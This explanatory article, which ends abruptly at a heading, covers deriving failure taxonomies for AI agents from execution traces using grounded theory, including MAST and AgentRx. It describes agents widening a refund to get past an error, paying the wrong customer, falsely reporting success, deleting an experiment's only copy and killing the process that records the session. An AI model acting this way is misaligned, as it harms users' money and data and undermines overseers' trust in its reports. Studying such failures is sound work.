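# Deriving failure categories for AI agents by coding and clustering their execution traces

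## What agent traces record and how grounded theory turns them into categories

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. The model calls tools, such as a search function, a database or a code editor, and uses the results to choose its next action. Agent software usually keeps a log of each run, and some researchers now read these logs in bulk to find out how agents fail. They give short labels to what they see, group the labels, and organise the groups into a failure taxonomy, which is a structured set of failure modes. A failure mode is a named, recurring way in which a run departs from what somebody intended.

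The procedure comes from grounded theory, a method sociologists devised in the 1960s for building categories out of field notes and interviews. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied it by hand to systems in which several agents work together. Other teams have used language models to do the labelling or algorithms to cluster thousands of runs. It is less clear whether the resulting categories mostly describe mistakes in doing a task or also identify runs in which an agent damaged something or hurt someone.

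### One run, step by step

Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a trace as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning, intermediate results and any other interactions. "Transcript" and "trajectory" mean the same thing. The run below is invented and far shorter than most; the traces that Cemri and colleagues read averaged over 15,000 lines. In it, a shop owner has an agent with access to orders, payments and email.

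1. The owner asks the agent to refund Mrs Okafor £40 for a lamp that arrived broken, and to email her when the refund has gone through.
2. The agent searches the orders for "Okafor". The search returns two orders, 4417 and 4471, from two different customers.
3. In its reasoning, the agent notes that it should open both orders to see which one contains a lamp.
4. It opens neither, and calls the refund tool for £40 on order 4471. The tool returns an error: no item in that order costs £40.
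5. The agent repeats the same call and gets the same error.
6. It calls the tool again, this time with the option to refund the whole order. The tool accepts and pays out £310.
7. The agent emails the customer on order 4471 to tell her that her refund is on its way.
8. It reports to the owner that Mrs Okafor has her money back.

Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent can report that it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. In the refund run, the agent's final report is false, and a reader can tell because the log includes the tool's replies at steps 4 and 6. Logs also omit much of what happens. This one doesn't show whether the wrong customer sent the money back. Some systems also leave out the model's reasoning, and without step 3 a reader wouldn't know that the agent had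 planned a check. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe such records as incomplete and tied to their context, so that an analyst has to reconstruct what happened from fragments.

A success rate records all eight steps as a single zero. Suppose the agent attempts a hundred refunds and completes seventy. Its success rate is 70 per cent whether the other thirty went to the wrong customer or stalled on a slow database. In the first case the owner should make the agent open the order before paying, but that repair would change nothing in the second. The rate can also stay the same when a repair removes one kind of failure and introduces another, so Cemri and colleagues recommend breaking results down by failure mode. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, make a similar criticism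 of run length and action counts, which are easy to collect for thousands of runs but explain little about why any of them failed.

### From incidents to categories

Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed grounded theory in the early 1960s while studying how hospital staff and terminal patients handled the news that the patients were dying. Staff seldom spoke to patients about death at the time. Charmaz (2006), a former student of both men, recounts this history in *Constructing Grounded Theory*. Quantitative sociologists of the day tended to deduce hypotheses from existing theory and test them. In *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967), Glaser and Strauss argued instead for building theory from systematically gathered and analysed data.

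The analyst starts with open coding, giving each incident in the record a short conceptual label without using a preset list. In the refund run, steps 3 and 4 together might get the label "plans a check, then skips it", step 5 "repeats a rejected call", step 6 "widens the request to get past an error", and step 8 "reports success without looking". Corbin and Strauss (1990), in *Grounded Theory Research*, treat such labels, rather than the raw events, as the unit of analysis. In their example, a patient rests between shaving and bathing. The analyst labels this "pacing" and can then apply the same label to similar incidents.

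Analysts decide which incidents belong together through constant comparison. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) gives the basic rule that an analyst coding an incident for a category compares it with earlier incidents in that category. Suppose a second trace shows an agent booking a hotel room for the wrong Mr Smith. The analyst might first give it the same label as the refund trace, then split the label after comparing the two, because the booking agent never noticed that there were two Smiths, while the refund agent noticed and went ahead anyway. Glaser's other rule is that after three or four rounds of coding for a category, when the analyst is thinking about theory as much as about the next incident, the analyst should stop and write a memo to record the idea while it is fresh. A memo on the refund run might raise the possibility that agents skip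 planned checks mainly when they can try a guess without penalty.

In axial coding, the analyst groups the labels and identifies how they relate. "Plans a check, then skips it" and "reports success without looking" could both go under missing verification. For each category, Corbin and Strauss also have the analyst look for the conditions that give rise to it, the context, the actions through which it appears and the consequences. If an agent guesses which of two customers with the same surname should get a refund, the condition is the shared surname, the context is a refund tool that pays out without a confirmation step, and the action is the guess. The scheme doesn't specify whether to record the consequence as "the task failed" or "£310 went to the wrong person", so the analyst decides.

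In selective coding, a late step that Lu and colleagues also call theoretical coding, the analyst chooses one core category and arranges the others around it. For the refund run and similar runs, the core category might be "treats a guess as settled". An analyst can build a taxonomy without this step, but then claims less. Pi and colleagues put taxonomies on the lowest of four levels of modelling, below timelines, causal accounts and models with feedback, because a taxonomy relates things to one another without specifying what causes what. They mapped 300 items of qualitative research onto a grid of such levels and found most existing automated systems at the low end. The distinction matters for repairing an agent. "Missing verification" is a reasonable category for the refund run, but whether the missing check caused the loss is a further claim. To find out, a developer would have to force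 the check and run the task again.

In theoretical sampling, the analyst chooses what to read next based on what the categories still lack. Corbin and Strauss imagine a researcher who notices that nurses' work varies in intensity. She then compares intensive care with home care, because she is sampling levels of intensity rather than nurses. After reading the refund run, an analyst would look for other runs where names are ambiguous but the payment tool requires confirmation, to see whether the agent then opens the order. Such a sample shows the range of a concept, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all runs have the same failure.

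Analysts stop reading at theoretical saturation, when more data yield nothing new. Glaser applied the idea to one category at a time. In the hospital study, nurses judged the "social loss" of a dying patient by age before anything else. Once the analysts had established this, they stopped coding incidents that only repeated it. They did code the case of an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality", since it went against the pattern. Cemri and colleagues applied saturation to their whole list of failure modes, reading until further analysis gave no new insights. Saturation holds only for the kind of data the analyst has been reading, so a thousand more refund runs would reveal little about how the same agent behaves with a hospital's records.

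Grounded theorists disagree about how much prior knowledge an analyst should use. *Discriminating among grounded theory approaches* (Rieger, 2018) compares three strands. In Glaser's, the researcher delays the literature review and needs no research question at the start. Strauss and Corbin let the literature inform a broad opening question, and they apply their scheme of conditions and consequences before a core category has emerged. Glaser criticized this as forcing data into preconceived categories. Charmaz holds that researchers always construct their categories, and she lets them start from existing concepts if they examine their own influence on the analysis.

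This quarrel is hard to avoid with agent traces, because anyone who opens a log to look for "failures" has already decided what sort of thing to look for, and an engineer who has spent a year debugging agents can't help expecting loops and missed checks. Charmaz's position seems more workable here. The analyst writes down these expectations and corrects them against the traces. Starting from the data doesn't guarantee that the categories will fit it. Charmaz cites the ethnographer Carolyn Ellis, who admitted that her grounded theory focus had led her to force details of a community's life into her own emerging categories.

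### Lists that experts write in advance

The alternative is to write the list of failure categories first. A security team might write down leaked passwords, unauthorised payments and deleted files before the agent has run, then check its runs against the list. Such a list can include events that nobody has seen yet, which matters when even one occurrence would be unacceptable. Two laboratories can also apply the same list and compare results. But the list alone is not evidence that any entry occurs in practice, or that its categories match real differences between runs.

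Lu and colleagues found several behaviours that a fixed list had missed. For ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the list had entries for invalid and impossible actions, but none for agents that produced no admissible action when the task required one. In GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, agents announced a change of plan and never carried it out. No single heading covered this, because the list had separate headings for different parts of an agent's thinking. Domain experts had built the list by reading roughly 500 runs per benchmark, so the gaps are more a reason to keep such lists open to additions than a reason to distrust experts.

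An analyst who derives categories from traces can point to the runs and steps behind each one. This evidence covers only those runs, and Cemri and colleagues state that their taxonomy may not cover every failure pattern. It is also uncertain that a second analyst would find the same categories. Glaser did not design grounded theory to guarantee the consistency that engineers may want from a taxonomy. He wanted to keep some vagueness and flexibility because they help in generating theory. Corbin and Strauss were more hopeful, and expected another investigator with the same theoretical perspective, the same general rules and similar conditions to arrive at the same general scheme.

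### Failure and harm

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run in which the system does not achieve its intended task objectives. This definition depends on how the task was written, and the written task can be flawed. Anthropic describes a test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking problem, discovered a loophole in the policy. The model failed the test as written but found a solution that was better for the customer, if not necessarily for the airline.

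Harm needs its own criterion. It includes damage to a person, property or a system, and acts that exceed the authority the agent was given. Examples are lost data, breaches of privacy and lost money. To judge harm, an analyst has to work out who or what is worse off, and the instruction may not mention them. The shop owner's request doesn't mention other customers' home addresses, but an agent that can read the orders can expose them. According to Anthropic, engineers at Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, made a similar distinction in their tests, with one criterion for not breaking things and another for doing what the user asked.

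Analysts define task-competence errors, such as wrong answers, loops and missed checks, by their effect on the task result. They define harm categories by what the agent damaged or whose authority it exceeded. One incident can fall under both kinds of category. A coder thinking about how the agent works might label the £310 payment at step 6 "widens the request to get past an error", while a coder thinking about the shop's bank account might label it "pays out money nobody authorised".

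A run may or may not complete its task, and in either case it may or may not do harm. The four examples below all begin with the shop owner's instruction about the lamp.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Task done** | The agent opens both orders, refunds £40 on the right one and emails the right customer. | The agent refunds and emails the right customer, but attaches the shop's full customer list, with home addresses, to the email. |
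| **Task not done** | The agent repeats a rejected refund call until it runs out of steps. No money moves, the agent reports that it could not finish, and the owner pays the refund herself. | The agent pays £310 to the wrong customer, and the buyer of the lamp gets nothing. |

A grader that checks only for a £40 refund and an email to Mrs Okafor would pass both runs in the top row, including the one with the address list. The columns are less distinct than they look in the table. A refund that never arrives is also a small loss to the customer, and she might have waited months for it if the agent had falsely reported success. The bottom-left run counts as harmless only because the owner learns of the failure at once and fixes it.

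Grounded theory gives coders no reason to favour either column, and they may label an exposed address as readily as a repeated call. Which of the four cells have researchers covered with the categories they derived from traces?

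## Choosing which runs to read and what to count as one failure

*Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) derived its taxonomy from 142 failed runs, and *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) released a benchmark and taxonomy built on 170. Both teams therefore studied runs from the bottom row of the refund table, where the agent has not done the task. Neither team would have seen a run in which the agent refunds Mrs Okafor correctly and then emails her the whole customer list, unless a grader noticed the attachment. Before writing any codes, an analyst has to decide where the runs come from, which of them to read, and how much of a run one label covers.

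### Where the runs come from

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an automatic grader. It suits this work because many agents can attempt the same tasks and the grader sorts the runs into passes and failures, but the sorting can be wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) checked the 50 tasks in τ-bench Airline, where an agent serves simulated airline customers, and found faults in 25. Nine had a policy inconsistent with the expected answer, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent passed on all five attempts from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Anyone coding the original failures would have spent time looking for agents' mistakes in runs where the task was broken. Song and colleagues took one of their five workloads from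 the same benchmark, so their counts may include some of these cases.

Deployment logs record runs that involve real customers and real money, but they usually come without a grader, so a person has to decide which runs went wrong. Complaints help, and Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, suggest sorting traces by user feedback. But a customer who receives £310 by accident may not complain. Kirgis and colleagues want the businesses that run agents to specify which events matter, because those businesses know their customers, industry and legal obligations.

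Researchers also discard runs before reading any. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work at the command line, combining seven models with three scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop). Running every combination on 240 tasks should have produced 5,040 runs, but 1,197 ended abnormally or never finished, mostly because of infrastructure faults. The team dropped these, then kept only the 89 tasks on which it could compare all 21 combinations, which left 1,794 runs. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), the annotators also excluded infrastructure failures. Barke and colleagues kept such failures as a category, which accounts for 14 per cent of their runs from Flash, an agent that investigates cloud service incidents.

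Dropping such runs is reasonable when the study is about the agent's reasoning, but agents sometimes cause the breakdown. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent killed the process recording its session. A filter for incomplete logs could easily remove a run like that.

The choice between one system and several also affects which categories turn up. In Barke and colleagues' data, requests that lacked necessary information caused a third of the failures on τ-bench's retail tasks, but none of the failures of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browse the web and handle files. Safety policies or website access blocks caused a fifth of Magentic-One's failures and none of the retail failures. An analyst who had read only the retail runs would have had no reason to create a category for these policies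 and blocks, and someone responsible for a single agent may not need one. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, advises people responsible for a single agent to build the taxonomy from their own system's traces, choosing traces that vary in task type, outcome, model version, run length and tools.

### Picking the next batch

After the first batch, the analyst uses theoretical sampling to look for runs that would fill gaps in the categories. This is easier with agent logs than on hospital wards, because software can search the logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests pulling out runs that hit an error or a step limit, tasks on which repeated attempts scored very differently, and successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. For the refund agent, the analyst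 might search for every payment that followed a rejected payment, then compare the runs in which the agent widened the request with those in which it stopped and asked.

A search finds only what its author thought to look for. Dubois and colleagues searched a set of cybersecurity runs for refusals using the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but reading the transcripts turned up other clear refusals that used none of these terms. Some random sampling should therefore continue alongside targeted sampling.

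Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare but critical cases, such as mental health crises that make up 5 per cent of a chatbot's conversations. This is a good way to learn what the cases look like, but the analyst has to correct for it before quoting any rate for the whole collection.

### Reading only the failures

An analyst who reads only the failed runs can miss most of the harmful side effects. Suppose 700 of 1,000 runs succeed, and 4 per cent of the successes and 6 per cent of the failures have a harmful side effect. That makes 28 harmful successes and 18 harmful failures. An analyst who reads every failed run and overlooks nothing finds 18 of the 46 cases, or 39 per cent, because there are more than twice as many successes as failures. The proportion falls as agents improve. If 900 runs succeed and the two rates stay the same, the analyst finds 6 of 42 cases, or 14 per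 cent.

Starting with failed runs still has a small advantage, but it can miss some kinds of harm. A hundred failed runs would contain about six harmful cases, compared with 4.6 in a hundred runs drawn at random, so an analyst short of time would find slightly more harmful cases per hour by reading failures. But the harm in successful runs will often be of a different kind. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. The agent succeeded because it deleted the data, so an analyst could read failed runs for a long time without seeing this pattern.

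Rahman and colleagues audited all 2,518 of their runs for safety, including the successful ones, and found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. The two language models used as judges disagreed about how many solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action. Their counts fell between 3 and 14, or about 0.3 to 1.2 per cent of the roughly 1,150 solved runs. Rahman and colleagues used a keyword scan to find candidates for the audit, so they may have missed actions they did not anticipate.

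Ordinary mistakes are much more common in successful runs. Zhao and colleagues found that 71 per cent of their successful runs had recovered from at least one error. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, a 2026 study of agents that search for and synthesise information, reports process errors in 36.9 per cent of successful runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 2026 study marks errors by span rather than by step.

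Successful runs are also useful for comparison. Zhao and colleagues found error messages or other visible signs of trouble in 72 per cent of failed runs and 74 per cent of successful ones. Among runs with such signs, the agent acted on at least one in 92 per cent of the successes, but did so before recovery became impossible in only 37 per cent of the failures. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend that analysts start by computing how often a behaviour occurs in each outcome group.

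A simple compromise is to read equal numbers of successes and failures and then weight the results. In the invented set, 150 successes would contain about 6 harmful cases and 150 failures about 9, for a raw rate of 15 in 300, or 5 per cent. Weighting the two groups by their true shares, 70 and 30 per cent, gives the correct rate of 4.6 per cent.

### What gets the label

The refund run goes wrong at five of its eight steps, from the first unchecked refund call to the false report. An analyst could count these as one failure or five.

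The coarsest option is to give the whole run one label. Song and colleagues reject this because it doesn't locate the part that needs repair. "Incorrect information retrieval" might mean that the agent misread a reply, never fetched a piece of data, or misunderstood the request. The finest option is to label every faulty action. Rahman and colleagues counted all mistakes and also counted first mistakes separately, and the two counts rank the causes differently. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, make up 45 per cent of all mistakes but only 24 per cent of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors make up 35 per cent of all mistakes and 46 per cent of first mistakes. Many of the bad commands resulted from an earlier wrong belief.

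Jarmak objects to counting every symptom because long runs then dominate the totals. She prefers to label the first upstream failure. To test whether an earlier step caused a later failure, the annotator asks whether that failure could still have happened in the observed way if the step had been correct and everything before it unchanged. The step is a plausible cause if the failure clearly couldn't have happened that way, and may be only a symptom if it could. If the trace doesn't show enough to decide, the annotator leaves the cause open.

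Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in 588 runs, about 43 per cent of the failures in their data, and left these runs out of their first-mistake analysis. Their definition of a mistake can also miss harmful actions. A step counts only if it changes the state of things, is wrong on the evidence available at the time, and takes the task off any path that could still lead to a solution. Deleting somebody's experiment to free up disk space may not count, because the task can still succeed. That's a good reason to run a separate safety audit, as they did.

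In Aegis, Song and colleagues label the first unsuccessful subtask. They borrow the idea of a subtask from automated planning, where a planner divides a large task into units and records the dependencies between them. "Change my flight tomorrow to the cheapest option" becomes four subtasks: get the customer's profile, get the reservations, find the cheapest alternative, and modify the booking. They start with one subtask for each tool call and split any that contain more than one logical operation. For example, they split modifying a booking into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and making the change.

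They applied this to 142 failed traces with 3,656 turns between agent and environment, from three models on airline, retail, file-system, customer-management and medical-record tasks. They found six failure modes: the agent fails to find information it needs, loses track of where it is, processes a tool's output wrongly, breaks a rule of the domain, disregards the user's instruction, or runs out of turns or tokens (the units of text a model processes). Locating the subtask where a failure occurs helps developers fix it. For example, medical agents often worked from incomplete histories because the records tool returned only part of a patient's record by default, and a developer can change that default.

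This method leaves out errors that the agent corrected and that didn't affect the outcome, as well as anything that happened after the first failure. When Song and colleagues improved the tools and reran the tasks, they found failures that the earlier ones had masked. With GPT-4.1 on 30 medical tasks, failures to find information fell from ten to zero, but the number of runs that exhausted their limits rose from zero to four. On the retail tasks, the count of failures to follow the user's instruction rose from zero to three.

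**AgentRx.** Barke and colleagues define a failure broadly, as any step that brought the agent no closer to a correct result, for instance because it broke a policy or made an invalid tool call. Three annotators independently coded runs from τ-bench retail, Flash and Magentic-One. In the first of two phases, they marked every failure, including those from which the agent later recovered. For each one, they wrote a coding memo with the step number, a concrete description of the event (an open code), and a reason for the failure.

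In the second phase, the annotators identified the critical failure, which is the earliest failure in the causal chain from which the agent does not recover. That failure alone determines the run's category. Throughout, they used constant comparison and periodically merged related codes into broader categories. Once they reached saturation, they froze the definitions and used them to code the remaining runs and recode the earlier ones.

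One Magentic-One run shows why Barke and colleagues wanted both phases. In Who&When, an earlier collection of failed multi-agent runs, annotators had blamed step 3, where a browsing agent could not access some documents. Barke and colleagues also marked the browsing problem, but noted that the coordinating agent worked around it by giving the job to a file-handling agent. That agent saved the download in one place and at step 33 tried to read it from another, where no file existed. The run never recovered, so step 33 is the critical failure, categorized as invention of new information.

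The full dataset has 39 runs from τ-bench, 42 from Flash, 44 from Magentic-One and 45 from the collections of Cemri and colleagues and Who&When. The annotators coded the last 45 entirely with the frozen list. The table shows the percentage of runs in each group whose critical failure belonged to each of the nine categories.

| Category | What happens at the critical step | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Other 45 |
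|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or plan adherence failure | The agent skips required steps or adds unplanned ones | 21 | 24 | 18 | 33 |
| Invention of new information | It adds, alters or omits facts without any basis in its inputs | 3 | 10 | 9 | 18 |
| Invalid invocation | It makes a malformed tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | It reasons wrongly from what a tool or another agent returned | 21 | 33 | 34 | 33 |
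| Intent–plan misalignment | It misunderstands the user's goal and plans for the wrong one | 15 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| Under-specified user intent | It lacks information needed to finish | 33 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Intent not supported | No available tool can do what the user asked | 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Guardrails triggered | A safety policy or access restriction blocks it | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| System failure | A tool or service is unreachable | 3 | 14 | 2 | 0 |

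The exhaustive first phase is valuable because an analyst who coded only critical steps would have missed invalid invocation in the three groups that shaped the taxonomy, where it was never the critical failure. The analyst would then have needed a new category for the one case among the other 45 runs.

The single label, however, discards most of the failures the annotators marked. They marked 295 in the Magentic-One runs, 55 in Flash and 52 in τ-bench, for a total of 402 in 125 runs, but only one per run counts towards the percentages above. Counting all of them would cause the problem Jarmak describes. One Magentic-One run, for example, has 22 marked failures, and in ten of them a browsing agent failed yet again to get the information it needed. Barke and colleagues keep the full list of events for each run, with a category for each, so another researcher can recount them. But the list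 might omit an action that helped the agent while damaging something else, unless a written policy prohibited it, because they define failure by progress toward the outcome.

Zhao and colleagues record three steps in each failed run: the step with the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovers, and the step where trouble first becomes visible. Across their 1,184 failed runs, the medians were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16, respectively. In one run, the agent's command to enter a project folder silently failed at step 2. By step 6 the agent was committed to building a website in the wrong place. No error message appeared until step 23, so a developer who labelled only the visible error would have placed the failure 21 steps too late.

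Even closely related definitions can select different steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, which is the first deviation that led to it, from the decisive step, which is the one whose correction would have avoided it. The main choices give the following results for the refund run.

| Unit | What the analyst labels | What drops out of the count |
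|---|---|---|
| Whole run | One failed refund | Where it went wrong |
| Every faulty action | Steps 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Which errors led to the others |
| First unsuccessful subtask | Finding the right order, at step 4 | The £310 payment and the false report |
| Earliest failure without recovery | Step 4, since the agent never goes back to check | The payment, though the memo for step 6 records it |
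| Three points in time | Error at step 4, first sign at step 4, no way back from step 6 | The email and the false report |

Step 4 is the right place to repair this agent, but no money moved there, so anyone counting losses also has to label step 6. I would give the run two separate codes, because a single label can't record both where to repair the agent and where the loss occurred.

### How many runs to read

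Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, advise developers to start with 100 diverse traces. Developers should annotate at least the first 30 themselves, before an AI assistant's suggestions can bias them, and continue past 100 as long as new traces reveal new failure modes or change existing ones. For products already in use, *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh traces in each cycle, plus 10 to 20 unusual ones a week. Nobody appears to have tested the number. Jarmak calls it "an unmeasured protocol choice" but still thinks the method is worth using because it leaves a record that others can audit.

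If a failure mode occurs in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs contain no example of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ for 100 traces.

| The mode occurs in | Chance that 100 runs miss it | Chance that 150 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of runs | 0.6% | 0.05% | 59 |
| 1% of runs | 37% | 22% | 299 |
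| 0.1% of runs | 90% | 86% | 2,995 |

A hundred traces are plenty for finding common failures, but even a sample of 150, as many as Cemri and colleagues coded by hand, would usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs. Reading many more by hand soon becomes impractical. Barke and colleagues spent 62.5 hours on 170 runs, or about 22 minutes each, and at that speed 2,995 runs would take roughly 1,100 hours.

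These figures are optimistic because they assume that the annotator notices every case and that the runs are independent. If the annotator notices only half the cases, finding a failure mode that occurs in 1 per cent of runs takes 598 runs instead of 299. Runs are often not independent, because researchers run many agents on the same few tasks. Zhao and colleagues' 1,794 runs, for example, cover 89 tasks. A hazard such as a nearly full disk with somebody's only backup on it might exist in only 1 per cent of possible tasks. A random choice of 89 tasks would then leave it out 41 per cent of the time, however many agents attempted them.

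Saturation doesn't solve this. Suppose an analyst stops after 20 runs in a row with nothing new. An unseen mode that occurs in 1 per cent of runs has an 82 per cent chance of not appearing in 20 runs. The same arithmetic applies to automated stopping rules. Rare modes can also add up. If there are 20 modes, each occurring in one run per thousand, an analyst who reads 150 runs will see about three of them on average, and the other 17 will together account for up to 1.7 per cent of runs.

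Saturation is decent evidence that an analyst has found the common failure modes in the kind of run sampled, but very weak evidence that they have found the rare ones. When 150 independent runs contain no case of a failure, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate is below about 2 per cent. A shop that processes 10,000 refunds a year could still send nearly 200 of them to the wrong customer.

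Rare harms call for a different kind of search. Kirgis and colleagues use the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. The analyst may need only a few confirmed incidents, and a person can quickly dismiss false alarms, so the search should flag anything that might be an incident, even if many of the flags are wrong. It can also cover every log instead of a sample. But someone has to think of deleted databases before searching for them, so this approach again relies on lists that experts write in advance.

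## Coding traces by hand, from first labels to a taxonomy

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is the best-known list of failure modes built by reading agent traces. Cemri and colleagues developed it in two stages. Annotators first coded about 150 traces without a predefined list and grouped their codes into draft failure modes. Three annotators then applied the draft to a few traces at a time and revised it where they disagreed. The finished taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three categories.

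### From open codes to a draft list

Cemri and colleagues began with five open-source multi-agent systems and collected at least 30 traces from each. They used theoretical sampling to choose systems that differed in purpose, organisation, implementation and agent personas. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, and ChatDev's agents play roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent has a planner that directs other agents to search, edit and run code. In AppWorld, a supervisor directs agents that each operate one service, such as Gmail or Spotify. AG2 is a general framework for building agents and managing their conversations.

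The team gave each system the kind of tasks it was built for, often from benchmarks on which its developers had reported results. The tasks were not meant to be artificially hard, but failure rates still ranged from 15 per cent for AG2, on a set of maths problems, to 87 per cent for AppWorld.

Six expert annotators each spent more than 20 hours reading the traces. At over 15,000 lines per trace, the 150 traces contain at least 2.25 million lines. If the annotators had divided the traces among themselves, finishing in 20 hours would have meant reading about five lines a second, so they must have skimmed unless they spent far longer than that. Skimming is sensible for logs full of repeated prompts and program output, but someone skimming will notice a loop more easily than a message that an agent should have sent and didn't.

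The annotators used open coding, shared their memos, and stopped at saturation. They then grouped related codes into failure modes and linked the modes into categories.

In the March 2025 version of their paper, Cemri and colleagues include a diagram of an early draft of the taxonomy, which lists 15 failure modes. The finished taxonomy drops two of them, "inefficient sequential execution" and "disruptive backtracking", and adds "loss of conversation history". The added mode's definition includes an agent returning to an earlier state of the conversation, so it probably covers some of the cases of backtracking.

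The draft also separated "weak verification" from "no or incorrect verification", so an annotator who saw an agent run one feeble test would have had to decide whether the check was weak or incorrect. The finished list has one mode for checks that agents skip or don't complete, and another for checks that they carry out incorrectly. These modes are easier to tell apart because the trace usually shows whether a check took place.

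Changes like these came out of a series of trials. Three annotators independently marked which failure modes occurred in each of five traces, and they agreed only weakly. They then discussed the traces until they agreed on every mode in every trace. Along the way they redefined modes, split some, merged others, and added or deleted a few. Agreement on traces they had already discussed would have shown little, so they tested the revised list on five new traces and later on five more. They agreed much better in both rounds.

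### The 14 failure modes

The table gives shortened versions of the definitions in the paper's appendix. The percentages come from the October 2025 version, in which Cemri and colleagues report on 1,642 runs from seven systems.

| Failure mode | What happens | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | | **44.2** |
| Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a constraint or requirement of the task | 11.8 |
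| Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role and may behave like another agent | 1.5 |
| Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats a step it has already completed | 15.7 |
| Loss of conversation history | The context is cut short and an agent falls back to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8 |
| Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on because they don't recognise that they should stop | 12.4 |
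| **Inter-agent misalignment** | | **32.3** |
| Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without good reason and loses its progress | 2.2 |
| Fail to ask for clarification | An agent meets unclear or incomplete information and doesn't ask about it | 6.8 |
| Task derailment | Agents drift away from the objective | 7.4 |
| Information withholding | An agent has information that another agent needs and doesn't pass it on | 0.85 |
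| Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent has told it | 1.9 |
| Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't follow from its own reasoning | 13.2 |
| **Task verification** | | **23.5** |
| Premature termination | Agents stop before they have exchanged the necessary information or met the objective | 6.2 |
| No or incomplete verification | Agents leave out some or all of the checks on their results | 8.2 |
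| Incorrect verification | Agents check their work but fail to validate it properly | 9.1 |

Several of the paper's examples come from ChatDev. When the researchers asked it for a chess game that accepts moves in standard notation, such as "Qd4", it wrote one that accepts pairs of board coordinates, which disobeyed the task specification. Another chess program passed ChatDev's review because the code compiled, although no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. An annotator would classify this as a verification failure. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes disobeyed its role by making final decisions that belonged to the chief executive.

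Some neighbouring modes are hard to tell apart. Loss of conversation history and conversation reset both leave agents without earlier information, but they belong to different categories. Loss of history means that recent messages drop out of the model's input, usually because of the software, while a reset means that the dialogue starts over. If an agent greets the other agents again late in a trace, an annotator may need to check what was in the model's context before choosing a label.

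### What the percentages count

The 14 shares add up to 100 per cent, allowing for rounding. They appear to be shares of all the labels that annotators assigned, because a run can show several failure modes and shares of runs would normally add up to more. An appendix to the October version supports this reading. In it, Cemri and colleagues count step repetition in 327 of 400 runs. If 15.7 per cent were a share of runs, the entire set of 1,642 would contain only about 258 runs with repeated steps.

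The percentages in the March version are shares of labels, but they can be roughly converted to shares of runs. All 14 percentages that Cemri and colleagues printed there correspond to whole numbers of labels out of 382, or about 2.5 labels for each of the 151 runs. The most common mode had 15.2 per cent of the labels, which is 58. Annotators mark a mode as present or absent in a run, so those 58 labels represent 58 runs, or 38 per cent of the total. Reading 15.2 per cent as the chance of that failure in a run would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 2.5.

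Shares of labels are also a poor measure of whether a repair worked. If a developer's system had the shares in the table and she stopped all step repetition, the share of every other failure mode would rise by almost a fifth, even though none of them had become more frequent. To see what her repair did, she needs to compare the proportion of runs with each mode before and after it.

People worked out the categories, but OpenAI's o1 labelled most of the 151 traces behind the March percentages, and a language model labelled the 1,642 runs behind the October percentages.

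The models in these runs range from CodeLlama, released in 2023, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and all are several generations behind the models of late 2026. The percentages also depend on how many runs came from each system, because AppWorld's agents tended to stop too early, while those of OpenManus, one of the two systems added after March, tended to repeat steps. The percentages are therefore best read as history, but the list itself was still in use in December 2025, when Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) and researchers at IBM applied it to agents that handle IT incidents.

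### What changed between versions

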